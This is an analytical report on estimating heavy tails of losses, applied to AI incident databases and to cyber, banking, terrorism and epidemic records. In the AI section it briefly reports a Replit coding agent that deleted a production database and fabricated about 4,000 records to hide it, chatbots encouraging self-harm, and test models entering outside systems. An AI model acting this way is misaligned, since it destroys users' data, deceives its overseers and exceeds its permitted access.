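The second step tests whether the remaining gap is larger than chance would produce. The analyst simulates many records from the fitted power law, refits each one and measures its gap. If no more than 10 percent of the simulated gaps are larger than the real one, the analyst rejects the power law. Passing the test doesn't establish a power law, especially in a small sample. In one experiment, the test could not reject a power law for samples of 100 or fewer, even when the data came from a lognormal or exponential distribution.

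The third step compares the power law with a rival such as the lognormal. For each loss above the threshold, the analyst takes the log of its probability density under the power law, subtracts the log of its density under the lognormal, and then adds up these differences. A positive total favors the power law, but if the total is small compared with its expected random variation, the test is inconclusive.

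It is often unclear whether a tail follows a power law or a lognormal. The power law passed the second step for 17 of 24 real data sets, but the third step ruled out the lognormal for only one data set, which the power law also fitted badly.

Part of the reason is that a lognormal can imitate any Pareto tail as closely as one likes. Let y be the logarithm of x/u, where x is the loss and u is the threshold. Above the threshold, the density of y is proportional to exp(−αy) for a Pareto and to exp(−by − y²/(2s²)) for a lognormal, where s is the standard deviation of the log losses and b depends on the threshold. As s grows with b held at α, the lognormal density approaches the Pareto density. Unless the test restricts the lognormal's parameters, the data can therefore be evidence against the Pareto but never against the lognormal.

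A record may contain too few losses to distinguish a Pareto from a lognormal, even when the two curves clearly differ. The first section compared the two distributions after matching them at the median and at $1 million. Among 1,000 incidents, the Pareto would produce on average 2.4 losses above $2 million, and the lognormal 0.7. One or two such losses would be unsurprising under either.

The distinction between a lognormal and a power law matters little for deciding whether to trust a sample mean, but it matters a great deal for estimating a 1-in-a-million loss, as the $1 million example showed. Taleb's 2018 paper plays down the distinction because a sufficiently spread-out lognormal makes the sample mean about as unreliable as a power law does. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman point out that models which agree within the data can differ enormously when extrapolated.

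Fitting a straight line to a histogram drawn on logarithmic scales is a popular shortcut, but it is much worse than any of these methods. On 10,000 simulated losses with a true α of 1.5, it produced estimates of α between 0.2 and 0.5, which would wrongly imply an infinite mean, and the calculated margins of error did not reflect this error.

### Missing, rounded and capped losses

Real records leave out many small losses, which affects the mean more than the tail index. Suppose losses are Pareto with α = 1.5 and a minimum of $10,000, but people report only those above $100,000. Then 97 percent of incidents go unrecorded, and the average recorded loss is $300,000, ten times the true mean. The record is complete above $100,000, so the estimate α̂ is unaffected.

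If the chance of reporting keeps rising with the size of a loss, the recorded losses have a lower tail index α than the true one. For example, if a loss ten times as large is twice as likely to be recorded, the index falls by about 0.3. A true α of 1.2 would then look like 0.9, and the analyst would wrongly infer an infinite mean. Confidential settlements of large claims would instead raise the recorded index.

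In a small record, missing the largest losses can badly distort the estimate. If the $9 million loss is absent from the ten-loss example, α̂ rises from 1.51 to 2.04, which suggests a finite variance. Capped losses are easier to correct for than missing ones. If an insurer records every loss above a $5 million policy limit as $5 million, treating that figure as exact gives an α̂ of 1.66. The usual correction counts only the nine uncapped losses in the numerator but keeps all ten logarithms in the sum, which gives 1.49.

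A real upper limit on losses, rather than on what people record, also makes the tail fall faster than a power law. Bouchaud and Potters show that if a power law eventually gives way to an exponential decline, the apparent tail index rises with the size of the losses. Extrapolating from moderate losses then overstates the chance of the largest ones.

Rounding matters most when the threshold u is only a few rounding units above zero. *Power-law distributions in empirical data* applied Hill's formula, which assumes continuous losses, to whole numbers starting at 1 and got a tail index of 3.46, although the true value was 1.5. Replacing u with u − ½ in the formula reduces the error to about 1 percent when u is at least 6 units, or $6 million for losses rounded to the nearest million dollars.

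### From one loss to a yearly total

Budgets and insurance contracts often depend on the total loss in a year. One might hope that adding up many incidents would make the total roughly normal, as the central limit theorem suggests, but for heavy-tailed losses this holds only near the middle of the distribution, if at all. An enormous total usually comes from one enormous loss, since two very large losses in the same year are much rarer than one. If a year brings λ incidents on average, and they are independent, then for large x,

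P(yearly total > x) ≈ λ × P(one loss > x).

The yearly total therefore has the same tail index as a single loss. *Understanding Operational Risk Capital Approximations* (2013) gives the general result, which covers both power-law and lognormal tails.

Suppose a company averages ten incidents a year, with losses distributed as in the $1 million example. Each incident has a 1 in 359,000 chance of costing more than $100 million, so the chance of at least one such loss in a year is about 1 in 36,000. The chance that the yearly total exceeds $100 million is higher, about 1 in 28,000, because the other incidents cost about $10 million between them and a single loss of $90 million would be enough. Under a normal distribution with the correct yearly mean ($10 million) and standard deviation ($4.2 million), the chance would be near 1 in 10^99.

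Banks use the same rule in reverse to estimate how much capital they need for operational losses such as fraud and system failures. *Robust Estimation of Operational Risk* (2010) attributes this version to Klaus Böcker and Claudia Klüppelberg, who showed in 2005 that if a bank has an average of λ losses a year, its 1-in-N yearly total is approximately its 1-in-λN single loss. With ten incidents a year, the total loss in a 1-in-100 year is roughly as large as the loss from a 1-in-1,000 incident.

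The approximation can fail badly when the tail is only moderately heavy. *Calculation of aggregate loss distributions* (2010) tests it with an average of 100 lognormal losses a year. When the log losses have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the approximation puts the 1-in-1,000 yearly total at 71, less than half the average yearly total of 165. It fails because so many ordinary losses accumulate that no single loss dominates the total. In the $1 million example, the 1-in-1,000 incident costs $9.5 million, which is less than an average year's total, so the approximation also fails for the 1-in-100 year. It becomes more accurate for rarer years and heavier tails, and adding the average cost of the other incidents corrects much of the error when the mean is finite.

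## Do records of AI incidents show Pareto or extreme-value tails?

Estimating a tail index requires a list of losses in one unit, such as dollars or deaths. Public databases now contain thousands of AI incidents, but most entries describe what happened without giving the size of the harm in any common unit. No published study appears to have fitted a tail to AI losses in money, deaths or people affected. These records therefore can't yet show whether such losses have a Pareto tail, a lognormal tail or something lighter.

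Two published results could be mistaken for evidence of a heavy tail. One is a power law with an exponent of 2.53 that describes news coverage. The other is a set of concentration indices that are highest for kinds of harm AI incidents rarely cause.

### What the databases contain

The AI Incident Database relies on people who submit reports, mostly news articles. Human editors group these submissions into incidents, which may be alleged harms or near misses. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen et al., 2026) reports 1,460 incidents and 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named people.

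The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor is larger, with 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. It takes clusters of articles from a news service and uses language models to identify the ones that describe an incident. The software uses a rolling four-day window, so a story that returns to the news months later can appear as a second incident.

Mengesha and colleagues searched both databases for US cases in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. The OECD monitor had 77 matching entries for 2025, but three individual cases remained after the researchers removed duplicates and general stories about the trend.

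The AI Incident Database had 12 matching entries for 2025, which together represented between 10,014 and 110,025 harms. Nearly all of these harms came from two entries, one about OpenAI's estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts and one about harmful chatbot characters. The average is between about 830 and 9,200 harms per entry, although half of the entries concern individual cases. A tail fitted to these 12 numbers would be very heavy, but it would not be heavy if the editors had left out the two summary entries.

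Neither database is close to complete. Using OpenAI's published figures, Mengesha and colleagues estimate that chatbots responded badly in about 4 million such conversations in 2025. The estimate is rough because they assume that other chatbots and their users resemble ChatGPT and its users. Most of these conversations probably led to no physical harm.

Another public repository, AIAAIC, has more than 4,500 reports of incidents and controversies. In *RiskNet*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) screened these reports and found that about 2,700 described a specific event in enough detail to match it with other reports. RiskNet combines both repositories with large news archives and groups 264,776 reports into 54,386 incidents. Its listed fields include the type of harm and a severity label, but not the amount lost.

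### Which incidents are missing?

An incident enters one of these databases only if someone detects the harm, recognizes that AI was involved, keeps a record and reports it, and the database then finds and accepts the report. If an incident had an independent 90 percent chance of passing each of these six steps, it would have a 53 percent chance of appearing. If each chance were 50 percent, the overall chance would be 1 in 64. Moderate differences at each step can therefore leave some kinds of incident almost entirely missing from the database.

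Mengesha and colleagues expect the databases to overrepresent sudden, dramatic harm to English-speaking consumers who complain publicly. They think the databases would probably never include, for example, a credit-scoring model that penalizes people from certain postcodes in a country where English is not the main language.

If larger losses are more likely to enter a record, the estimated tail index will be too low, making the tail look too heavy, as the previous section explained. But large losses are not always newsworthy. A slow harm spread over millions of people could be among the largest and still go unreported, which would make the recorded tail too light. The direction of the overall error is unknown.

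Companies also have a reputational reason not to disclose internal failures, and the law does not yet require them to publish much. California's reporting rules cover only a handful of AI developers and the most serious events, and they do not require public disclosure. The European Union's AI Act requires more companies to report serious incidents, but no authority has a duty to combine or publish the reports.

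Near misses also complicate the estimates. Hazards, which by definition have not yet caused harm, make up 37 percent of the OECD monitor's entries. In 2026, several AI companies disclosed that models under test had entered real outside systems. Counting such events as losses of zero, rather than leaving them out, lowers both the average loss and the estimated share of incidents above any threshold. It doesn't change the fitted tail index, which depends only on the losses above the threshold.

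### Ratings from 1 to 5

The AI Incident Tracker at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) is the closest thing to a consistent measure of severity. It uses a language model to rate the incidents in the AI Incident Database for ten kinds of harm, including physical harm, financial loss and invasion of privacy. MIT's *Harm Taxonomy* describes a scale from 1 ("negligible") to 5 ("catastrophic").

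When the tool launched, according to *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025), the model first summarized each incident and listed the harms. A second request then rated their severity using only that list, because commentary in the original articles had led to errors. Spot checks suggested that about 20 percent of incidents had a rating one or two points away from a human's. MIT now reports that the model's output agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other, but still treats patterns in the data as only "indicative".

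Even perfectly accurate ratings would have no meaningful variance or tail index, because they only rank incidents by severity. Suppose 99 incidents are rated 1 (negligible) and one is rated 5 (catastrophic). The ratings have a mean of 1.04 and a standard deviation of 0.4. But if a catastrophic loss is 10,000 times as large as a negligible one, the losses have a mean of 101 times the negligible loss and a standard deviation of 995 times it. Ratings also can't go above 5, so their variance is always finite, even if the losses have infinite variance.

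Ratings would be more useful if each level began at a known dollar amount. Suppose 40 incidents rate 4 or higher, and ten of them rate 5. If the minimum loss for level 5 is ten times the minimum for level 4, a Pareto tail must satisfy 10^α = 4, so α is 0.60 and the mean is infinite. If it is only three times as large, 3^α = 4, so α is 1.26 and the mean is finite.

MIT's scale includes measurable criteria, so this calculation might be possible for financial loss. But the top level, level 5, has no upper limit, so a loss just inside it and a loss a thousand times larger receive the same rating. The ratings therefore could not be used to test whether the power law continues beyond the start of level 5, where the catastrophic losses are.

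The other problem is that very few incidents get the top rating. In a June 2026 copy of the data, 1,166 of 1,498 incidents are rated 1 for direct financial harm, and only ten are rated 5. If the model wrongly gave a 5 to ten more incidents that deserved a 4, the top group would double. In the example with 40 incidents, the same error would cut α from 0.60 to 0.30.

The tracker's data also has fields for the number of people involved. Because these fields hold actual counts, they might support a tail fit if the news reports behind them give reliable numbers.

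### Concentrated ratings are not concentrated losses

The June 2026 figures come from Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026), in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, who wanted a way to set priorities among harms without treating ranks as amounts. Each of the 1,498 incidents has three ratings for each of ten kinds of harm: one for direct harm, one for indirect harm and one for harm that the model infers. That makes 44,940 ratings in all. (Some are zero, which the study treats as no recorded harm.)

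The study uses versions of the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality that is zero when everyone has the same amount. Here the index measures how unevenly incidents are spread across the five severity levels. Let a_is be the number of incidents at level i for rating type s, and let ā_s be the average of that number over the five levels. The main index is

R = (1/150) Σ_i Σ_j √( Σ_s (a_is − a_js)² / ā_s² ).

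The measure is zero if every level has the same number of incidents and 0.4619 if all the ratings are at one level. The table compares it with the study's separate score for direct severity, which is higher when more of the ratings are near the top of the scale.

| Kind of harm | Concentration index | Direct severity score |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental | 0.461 | 0.250 |
| Infrastructure | 0.459 | 0.251 |
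| Property | 0.450 | 0.260 |
| Physical | 0.438 | 0.273 |
| Democracy | 0.420 | 0.274 |
| Financial | 0.391 | 0.306 |
| Differential treatment | 0.387 | 0.305 |
| Privacy | 0.378 | 0.311 |
| Civil rights | 0.370 | 0.316 |
| Malicious content | 0.359 | 0.359 |

The two columns rank the harms in almost the reverse order. Environmental harm has the highest concentration because nearly every incident has the same low environmental rating. Its index would be just as high if nearly every incident were rated an environmental catastrophe, because the formula does not depend on how severe each level is.

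Giudici and colleagues warn that a high index does not by itself mean a harm is more severe, but they suggest that the most concentrated harms may deserve a closer look when people decide what to prevent first. The table gives little support for this suggestion, because most of the harms with a high index are ones that the incidents did not cause to any serious degree.

Concentration can be informative about a tail if it measures losses in dollars. An exact Pareto distribution with α above 1 has a Gini index of 1/(2α − 1), so greater inequality means a heavier tail. Misreading the environmental figure of 0.461 as a Gini index of losses would give an α of 1.58 and imply infinite variance. Even if losses did have a Gini index of 0.461, that would not establish a power law, because a lognormal distribution whose log losses have a standard deviation of 0.87 has the same index.

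### A power law in news coverage

In RiskNet, Zhang and colleagues fitted a power law to the number of news reports about each incident. The average was 4.87 reports. About 30 percent of incidents had a single report, while the largest had 151. The fitted exponent for the tail was 2.53. If this is the exponent of the density, as in Newman's notation, the tail index is 1.53.

Report counts measure attention, and we could infer a tail index for harm from them only if we knew how attention depends on harm. If the number of reports is proportional to the loss raised to the power b, the tail index of the losses is b times the tail index of the reports. For example, if a loss has to be four times as large to get twice the coverage, b is one half, and a tail index of 1.53 for coverage becomes 0.77 for losses. In practice, coverage follows losses much less closely than any such formula implies. The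 dispute over Air Canada's chatbot involved only $812 but drew press coverage in the United States.

The shape of the tail also depends on how the software groups the reports. For each report, it looks for matches among the 150 most similar reports in each of two searches. It then adds a report to a group only if the report matches every member. The largest group has 151 reports, or one report plus 150 others, so the search limit may have stopped it from growing. In early tests, a looser rule that merged groups through any chain of matches produced a single group of more than 260,000 reports.

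### Are the largest losses growing?

As described in the first section, Trout and colleagues claim in their insurance report that frontier AI incidents are becoming rarer per unit of use and that the worst losses are becoming larger.

The incident index averages four series: generative AI cases in the AI Incident Database, lawsuits, OpenAI's disclosures and Anthropic's disclosures. The company disclosures count things like banned accounts and reports of illegal content, so they include misuse that the companies stopped, and they tend to rise when a company gets better at detecting misuse. Between 2023 and 2025, database incidents roughly doubled and lawsuits roughly tripled, but OpenAI's figures rose fivefold in the last year alone. Without OpenAI's disclosures, the index rises 2.5-fold over the two years instead of 3.8-fold.

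Usage rose about 19-fold over the same period, so the conclusion that incidents grew more slowly than usage does not depend much on these choices. Trout and colleagues recalculated the ratio of incidents to usage after removing each series and each pair of series, and it still fell in 44 of 45 cases. In the exception, they removed the database incidents and the lawsuits, leaving only company disclosures with little data for 2023.

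The level of either count is much less certain. The lawsuit series has 173 cases over three years after filtering, but the same report cites about 800 AI-related suits by US consumers in 2025 alone.

Trout and colleagues acknowledge that three yearly figures can't establish a statistical trend and that the index combines actual harms with near misses. They also point out that a falling ratio gives no information about how losses are distributed.

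The evidence for growing losses consists of examples. These include the Air Canada and Google cases from the first section and a growing number of wrongful-death suits, which Trout and colleagues think could each settle for millions or tens of millions of dollars. They also cite experiments in which AI systems' capabilities improved faster than their reliability. Losses plausibly grow as companies trust AI with more important work, but no systematic record identifies these examples as the largest losses of their years.

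The largest loss also tends to grow when incidents become more common, even if the distribution of losses stays the same. If the number of incidents quadruples, the typical largest Pareto loss rises by a factor of 4^(1/α), which is 1.7 when α is 2.5 and 2.5 when α is 1.5. The increase from $812 to tens of millions is far larger than that, but much of it may come from the choice of the first example. An automated trading error cost Knight Capital $460 million in 2012, so if automated trading counts as AI, the largest of these losses was also the earliest.

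Growth in AI use also makes it hard to fit an extreme-value distribution to the largest loss of each year. The method needs many maxima from comparable periods, and a year with 19 times as much AI use as two years earlier is not comparable with that earlier year. An analyst who ignored the growth could mistake its effect for a heavier tail.

Trout and colleagues forecast only that the loss distribution "could become heavy-tailed" if people make little effort to control the largest risks, partly because so many businesses depend on the same few AI models. The lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which produced the index, and several co-authors work for insurers and brokers. These companies benefit if AI is reliable enough to insure but risky enough to need insurance. The other co-authors include academics and employees of AI companies, but being listed as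 a co-author does not imply endorsing every claim.

### The few losses with a price

Insurers usually estimate losses from past claims, but Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) state in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* that systematic claim histories do not yet exist for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. As a substitute, they collected 31 public events, 28 of them with loss amounts, ranging from $812 to $2.3 billion. They used the amounts only to check that their simulated losses were of a plausible size, not to estimate how often such losses occur.

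They list 14 of these events individually. Only two clearly involve generative AI, and together those two cost $5,812. Most of the others are cyberattacks or ordinary software failures. The table combines some of these events with the cases that Trout and colleagues describe.

| Event | Date | Amount | What the amount represents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air Canada's chatbot invents a refund policy | 2022, decided in 2024 | $812 | Payment to one customer |
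| Lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* cite cases that an AI made up | 2023 | $5,000 | Court penalty |
| Google's AI search makes false statements about Wolf River Electric | 2025 lawsuit | Tens of millions | Contracts the company says it lost |
| Wrongful-death suits over chatbots | 2025–2026 | Perhaps millions or tens of millions each | A forecast of settlements |
| Copyright suits over AI training | Pending in 2026 | Billions | The scale of the cases |
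| Knight Capital's trading error | 2012 | $460 million | Trading loss, before modern AI |
| Delta's disruption after a faulty CrowdStrike update | 2024 | $500 million | Delta's own disputed figure, not an AI failure |
| Cyberattack on Change Healthcare | 2024 | $2.3 billion | Company projection, not an AI failure |

The largest amounts that do involve AI are allegations, forecasts or unsettled claims. Courts may decide that the AI caused only part of the harm, or none of it. In the wrongful-death cases, a court would have to separate the chatbot's influence from other possible causes of the death.

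A settlement also doesn't measure the harm, because its size depends on the strength of the evidence, the law and how much each side wants to avoid a trial. Trout and colleagues expect large settlements partly because the defendants have "deep pockets", so the same death could appear as a larger loss if a richer company was responsible. When an incident leads to neither a lawsuit nor an insurance claim, there may be no figure for the loss. Trout and colleagues describe a coding agent from Replit that deleted a production database and then invented about 4,000 records to cover it up, but they give no cost.

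Hill's estimator gives unstable results on the 14 losses that Xu and colleagues list. The estimated tail index is 1.34 for the five largest losses, 1.03 for the nine largest and 0.29 for the eleven largest, so an analyst could report a finite or an infinite mean depending on how many losses they included. The estimate drops sharply because the tenth-largest loss is $190 million and the eleventh is only $15 million. The gap arises because the researchers chose examples to cover a wide range of sizes. A random sample of incidents would include far more small losses for each large one.

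The index also depends heavily on one uncertain figure, the $2.3 billion loss for Change Healthcare, which is a projection by the company. Without it, the eight remaining losses above $190 million give an index of 1.28 instead of 1.03. This change lowers the implied average of losses above $190 million from $6.5 billion to about $870 million.

Better selection would help, but there would still be too few losses. If all 28 amounts were comparable AI losses from a true Pareto tail, and the estimated index were 1.5, its 95 percent interval would run from about 0.9 to 2.1. That range allows for both an infinite mean (an index of 1 or less) and a finite variance (an index above 2). Published losses from large cyber catastrophes are also too few for a proper test of a power law, according to *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (2026).

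Some modelers make up for the missing data by assuming a tail. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025) proposes starting with a distribution from a similar system without AI, such as a conventional warehouse robot. The modeler then adds a small probability ε of an extreme failure, whose size follows a generalized Pareto distribution with a positive shape parameter ξ. Experts can choose ε and ξ and revise them as data from real AI systems arrive.

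The choice of ξ then largely determines the catastrophic risk. Suppose ε is 1 percent, the scale of the extreme losses is $1 million, and ordinary losses are much smaller. The 1-in-100,000 loss is $23 million if the experts choose a ξ of 0.3 and $313 million if they choose 0.8, and neither figure is based on AI loss data.

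## What do records of cyber-attacks and other comparable losses show?

Loss records are much longer for cyber-attacks, bank fraud and software failures than for AI incidents. Most power-law fits to these records give a tail index below 2, which implies an infinite variance. Many give an index below 1, which would make the mean infinite too, but that result is less certain, especially when losses are measured in money.

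### Stolen identities

Early studies counted the identities lost in each breach, because companies disclosed those more often than costs. *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks* (Maillart and Sornette, 2008) analyzed 956 breaches between 2000 and 2008, mostly in the United States. Above about 70,000 identities, the tail followed a power law with an index of 0.7 ± 0.1. There were fewer small breaches than the power law predicts, probably because many were never publicly listed.

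With an index of 0.7, a list twice as long typically contains about 2.7 times as many stolen identities, so the internet can seem to be getting more dangerous even if the attacks stay the same.

Maillart and Sornette attribute the heavy tail of breach sizes to the sizes of the organizations breached. The size of the largest breaches grows as the number of employees to the power 1.3, and organization sizes follow a power law with an index near 1. If an intruder can take many records about as easily as a few, the index for breaches should be about 1/1.3, or 0.77, which is close to the estimated index.

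Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest (2016), in *Hype and heavy tails*, also included small breaches. They tried more than 20 distributions on 2,253 American breaches from 2005 to 2015. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test rejected all except the lognormal, which still fitted the largest breaches poorly.

Edwards and colleagues consider the earlier result's power-law tail indistinguishable from the tail of their lognormal, even though a lognormal has a finite mean and variance. Their estimates for malicious breaches show the similarity. The median is 3,141 records, and the logarithm of the size has a standard deviation of about 3.3. A lognormal with these values falls like a power law with an index of 0.45 near 70,000 records, 0.85 near 10 million and 1.25 near a billion. Its mean is finite but 216 times its median.

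Under the same model, yearly totals can rise sharply without any underlying trend. The security company Symantec reported that the number of exposed records rose by 493 percent from 2012 to 2013. Much of the rise came from a single breach, first reported as exposing 200 million records, a figure later revised to 3.1 million. The corrected rise was 282 percent, but when Edwards and colleagues simulated breaches with no trend, 17.6 percent of year-to-year changes were at least that large.

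Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette (2015), in *The Extreme Risk of Personal Data Breaches & The Erosion of Privacy*, looked for an upper limit on the size of a breach. They took 619 breaches of more than 50,000 records each between 2007 and 2015 and fitted a Pareto distribution with a maximum. The distribution's index fell from 0.57 to 0.37 over that period, which means the tail was getting heavier. They estimated the maximum at about 200 million records and expected it to grow by half in the next five years.

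That maximum was far too low. *Time dynamics of cyber risk* (Eling, Ibragimov and Ning, 2023) cites a breach at Yahoo that affected nearly 3 billion accounts, about 15 times the estimated maximum. The breach happened in 2013, within the period that Wheatley and colleagues studied, but Yahoo had not yet disclosed it. The data appeared to have an upper limit only because the largest breach was missing.

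*CyberRisk Prediction using Machine Learning and Extreme Value Theory* (Sadefo Kamdem and Selambi Kapsa, 2025) still finds a power-law tail in the number of affected records and reports that a Fréchet distribution describes that number well.

### Why records and money have different tails

The cost of a breach usually grows more slowly than the number of records. Edwards and colleagues use a formula that a security analyst named Jacobs fitted to private data. For a breach of s records, the cost c in dollars is

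ln c = 7.68 + 0.7584 ln s.

A breach of 1,000 records then costs about $410 per record, and a breach of 80 million costs about $27 per record. Total cost grows as the number of records to the power 0.76, so a tail index of 0.7 for records becomes 0.7/0.76, or about 0.92, for dollars.

If every record cost the same, the two indices would be equal. Forecasts depend heavily on the choice of cost formula. Using the same simulations, Edwards and colleagues projected that three years of American breaches could cost up to $179 billion at a flat $201 per record, but only up to $19.9 billion under Jacobs's formula.

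Eling and colleagues attribute the heavier tail of record counts to the rapid growth of data storage, which lets one intrusion expose ever more records. A company's costs also leave out most of the harm to the people whose data it lost, so a lighter tail in company costs doesn't show that total harm has a lighter tail.

### Cyber losses in money

*What are the actual costs of cyber risk events?* (Eling and Wirfs, 2019) was the first study of actual costs across many kinds of cyber incident. Eling and Wirfs fitted a generalized Pareto distribution to the largest losses among 1,579 incidents from a commercial database of operational losses. Chen and Wang report that the fit gave tail indices of 0.6 to 0.7, which would mean an infinite average cost.

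The 2023 study by Eling and colleagues is less conclusive. It covers 2,123 cyber losses from SAS's database of publicly reported losses above $100,000, and 5,789 from Advisen's database. Advisen lists 111,253 incidents, so about 95 percent have no known cost. The researchers ranked the largest losses, subtracted one half from each rank, and plotted the logarithm of the result against the logarithm of the loss. They then fitted a straight line, whose slope is −α.

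| Cyber losses in money | Losses in the tail | Tail index | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisen, malicious | 87 | 0.90 | 0.63 to 1.17 |
| Advisen, negligent | 34 | 0.64 | 0.33 to 0.94 |
| SAS, malicious | 67 | 0.97 | 0.64 to 1.29 |
| SAS, negligent | 43 | 1.15 | 0.66 to 1.64 |

Eling and colleagues conclude that the mean and variance are infinite in most cases. The evidence for an infinite variance is good, because all four intervals for the tail index lie below 2, the value above which the variance is finite. The evidence for an infinite mean is much weaker, because three of the four intervals include 1, the corresponding threshold for the mean.

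Selective reporting could also explain an index slightly below 1. The reporting bias assumed in the earlier example lowers the index by about 0.3, so if the same bias applied here, the true index for malicious losses would be about 1.27 rather than 0.97. Eling and colleagues looked for reporting bias by comparing incidents before and after American states required companies to disclose breaches. They found little sign of it, but their test covers only breaches of personal data.

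A mean and a standard deviation describe cyber losses poorly. The 2,476 malicious incidents with a known cost in the Advisen data have a mean cost of $17.8 million and a standard deviation of $271 million, but half of them cost less than about $150,000 and three quarters cost less than about $1.1 million. *Averages don't characterise the heavy tails of ransoms* makes a similar argument about ransom payments.

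A much larger sample suggests a finite mean. *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (Dacorogna, Debbabi and Kratz, 2022) studied 60,985 losses that victims reported to the Gendarmerie, the French police force for rural areas and small towns. The method used fits the whole distribution at once and automatically chooses where the tail starts. It placed that point at about €10,000, which 3.4 percent of the losses exceeded, and estimated a tail index of 1.24.

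Dacorogna and colleagues describe their tail-index estimate of 1.24 as very stable, with a range of 1.21 to 1.26, but Hill's estimator gives only 1.04 at the same threshold. They regard the two as compatible because their interval for Hill's estimate runs from 0.73 to 1.8. That interval seems to be ten times too wide. With about 2,070 losses above the threshold, their formula gives roughly 1.00 to 1.09, which excludes 1.24. Both estimates are above 1, so the mean is probably finite, but with an index of 1.04 it would be nearly impossible to estimate from a sample.

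The victims in this sample are mostly individuals and small businesses, which have less to lose than the companies in commercial databases. If the size of the victim limits the loss, as Maillart and Sornette argue, this sample should have a lighter tail.

### Attacks on many companies at once

Insurers worry most about a single event that harms many customers at once. In *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (September 2026), Henderson, Solomko and colleagues used a language model to sort insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 and found more than 150 events with at least two victims. They had no reliable figures for total cost, so they measured each event by its number of victims, adjusted for how many claims they had from that year.

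The fitted power law has a density exponent of 1.74 and therefore a tail index of 0.74, so raising the size threshold tenfold makes events above it about 5.5 times as rare. The power law passed the usual goodness-of-fit test. A lognormal and a power law with an exponential cutoff fitted slightly better, but the differences were not statistically significant.

The largest event in Henderson and colleagues' data is the 2023 attack on users of the file-transfer program MOVEit, which they value at $2 billion. Extrapolating from their data, they expect a $200 billion event about once every 206 years, which they regard as serious but manageable for insurers.

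That waiting time is probably an overestimate. It is an average over 10,000 resampled versions of the data, and a few versions with light tails raise it by implying extremely long waits (the standard deviation is 621 years). The fitted index of 0.74 and the study's figure of 4.2 years for a MOVEit-sized event imply a wait of about 127 years.

Treating $200 billion as the worst case also leaves out larger, rarer events that add more to the average loss. On the study's own figures, a $20 billion event every 28 years costs $0.7 billion a year on average, a $200 billion event every 206 years costs $1 billion, and a $2 trillion event every 906 years costs $2.2 billion. The contribution must grow in this way when the index is below 1. Henderson and colleagues suggest that defensive reactions may limit the largest events, as when companies shut down their computers during the NotPetya attack of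 2017. This is plausible, but their model does not include such reactions.

### Bank losses from fraud and failure

Banks faced the same questions two decades ago. In 2004, Marco Moscadelli, an economist at the Bank of Italy, published a study of about 47,000 operational losses that 89 banks had reported to the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards. He fitted generalized Pareto distributions to the largest losses in eight lines of business.

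Chen and Wang summarize the eight tail indices as ranging from 0.7 to 1.2. Six were below 1, but only two significantly so. At an index of 0.72, a loss ten times as rare is about 24 times as large, so a capital requirement based on rare losses can quickly exceed what any bank could hold.

Johanna Nešlehová, Paul Embrechts and Valérie Chavez-Demoulin responded in 2006 with *Infinite Mean Models and the LDA for Operational Risk*. They accepted that operational losses are very heavy-tailed, but warned against taking an infinite mean at face value. A few extreme losses can determine the estimate, and combining losses from different sources can make a small, unusual group seem typical.

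Suppose 90 percent of losses follow a Pareto distribution with an index of 1.4, and the other 10 percent follow one with the same minimum but an index of 0.7. The smaller group produces about three quarters of the losses more than 100 times the minimum. An analyst who fitted one tail to all the data would find an index well below 1.4 and might conclude that losses in every business line have an infinite mean, when most don't. The combined losses do have an infinite mean, so analyzing the groups separately matters most for deciding which activity to fix.

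In later data, bank-style operational losses have a tail index close to the boundary of 1. Eling and colleagues also analyzed 18,287 operational losses unrelated to cyber-attacks, drawn from all industries in the SAS database. The index was 1.05 for malicious losses and 1.11 for negligent ones, and both intervals include 1. Some related losses have heavier tails. Chen and Wang cite an index of 0.65 for detected corporate fraud and 0.6 to 0.7 for nuclear accidents.

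### Deaths from terrorism, wars and pandemics

If AI contributes to mass harm, deaths may be a better unit than dollars for measuring losses. In 2013, Aaron Clauset and Ryan Woodard asked whether the attacks of September 11, 2001 were a statistical outlier. In their data on 13,274 deadly terrorist attacks between 1968 and 2007, the September 11 attacks killed nearly six times as many people as the next deadliest attack.

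The tail index was about 1.4, so the mean is finite but the variance is infinite. Clauset and Woodard repeatedly resampled the record and refitted the tail to account for uncertainty about the index. They estimated an 11 to 35 percent chance of at least one attack of that size over the whole period, depending partly on the tail model. The attack was therefore not especially surprising, even though nothing close to it had happened before.

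Wars and pandemics have heavier tails still, but they can't kill more people than there are. Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb dealt with this limit by stretching the data. If L is the smallest death toll in the study, H is the world's population and Y is the toll of one event, they define

Z = L − H ln((H − Y)/(H − L)).

The transformed toll Z is almost equal to the actual death toll Y when few people die, but it rises without limit as Y approaches the world population H. With a population of 7.7 billion, a toll of 1 million barely changes, while a toll of half the population becomes 5.3 billion and a toll of 99 percent becomes 35 billion. Cirillo and Taleb fit an ordinary generalized Pareto distribution to Z and then convert the result back into deaths. The converted distribution has a finite mean, which they call the "shadow mean".

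For 565 armed conflicts over about 2,000 years, the tail index of Z was below 1 and the shadow mean was more than three times the sample mean. A 2020 paper on 72 major epidemics found an index of about 0.62. Historical death tolls are unreliable, so each was also replaced many times with values drawn from between its low and high estimates, which made little difference to the tail.

As with a simple cap on losses, the average still depends on the limit. The estimates for epidemics imply that those killing more than 200,000 people kill about 57 million on average. If the limit were reduced to 1 billion deaths, the same calculation would give 25 million. No recorded epidemic comes close to either limit, so we can't use the data to choose between them.

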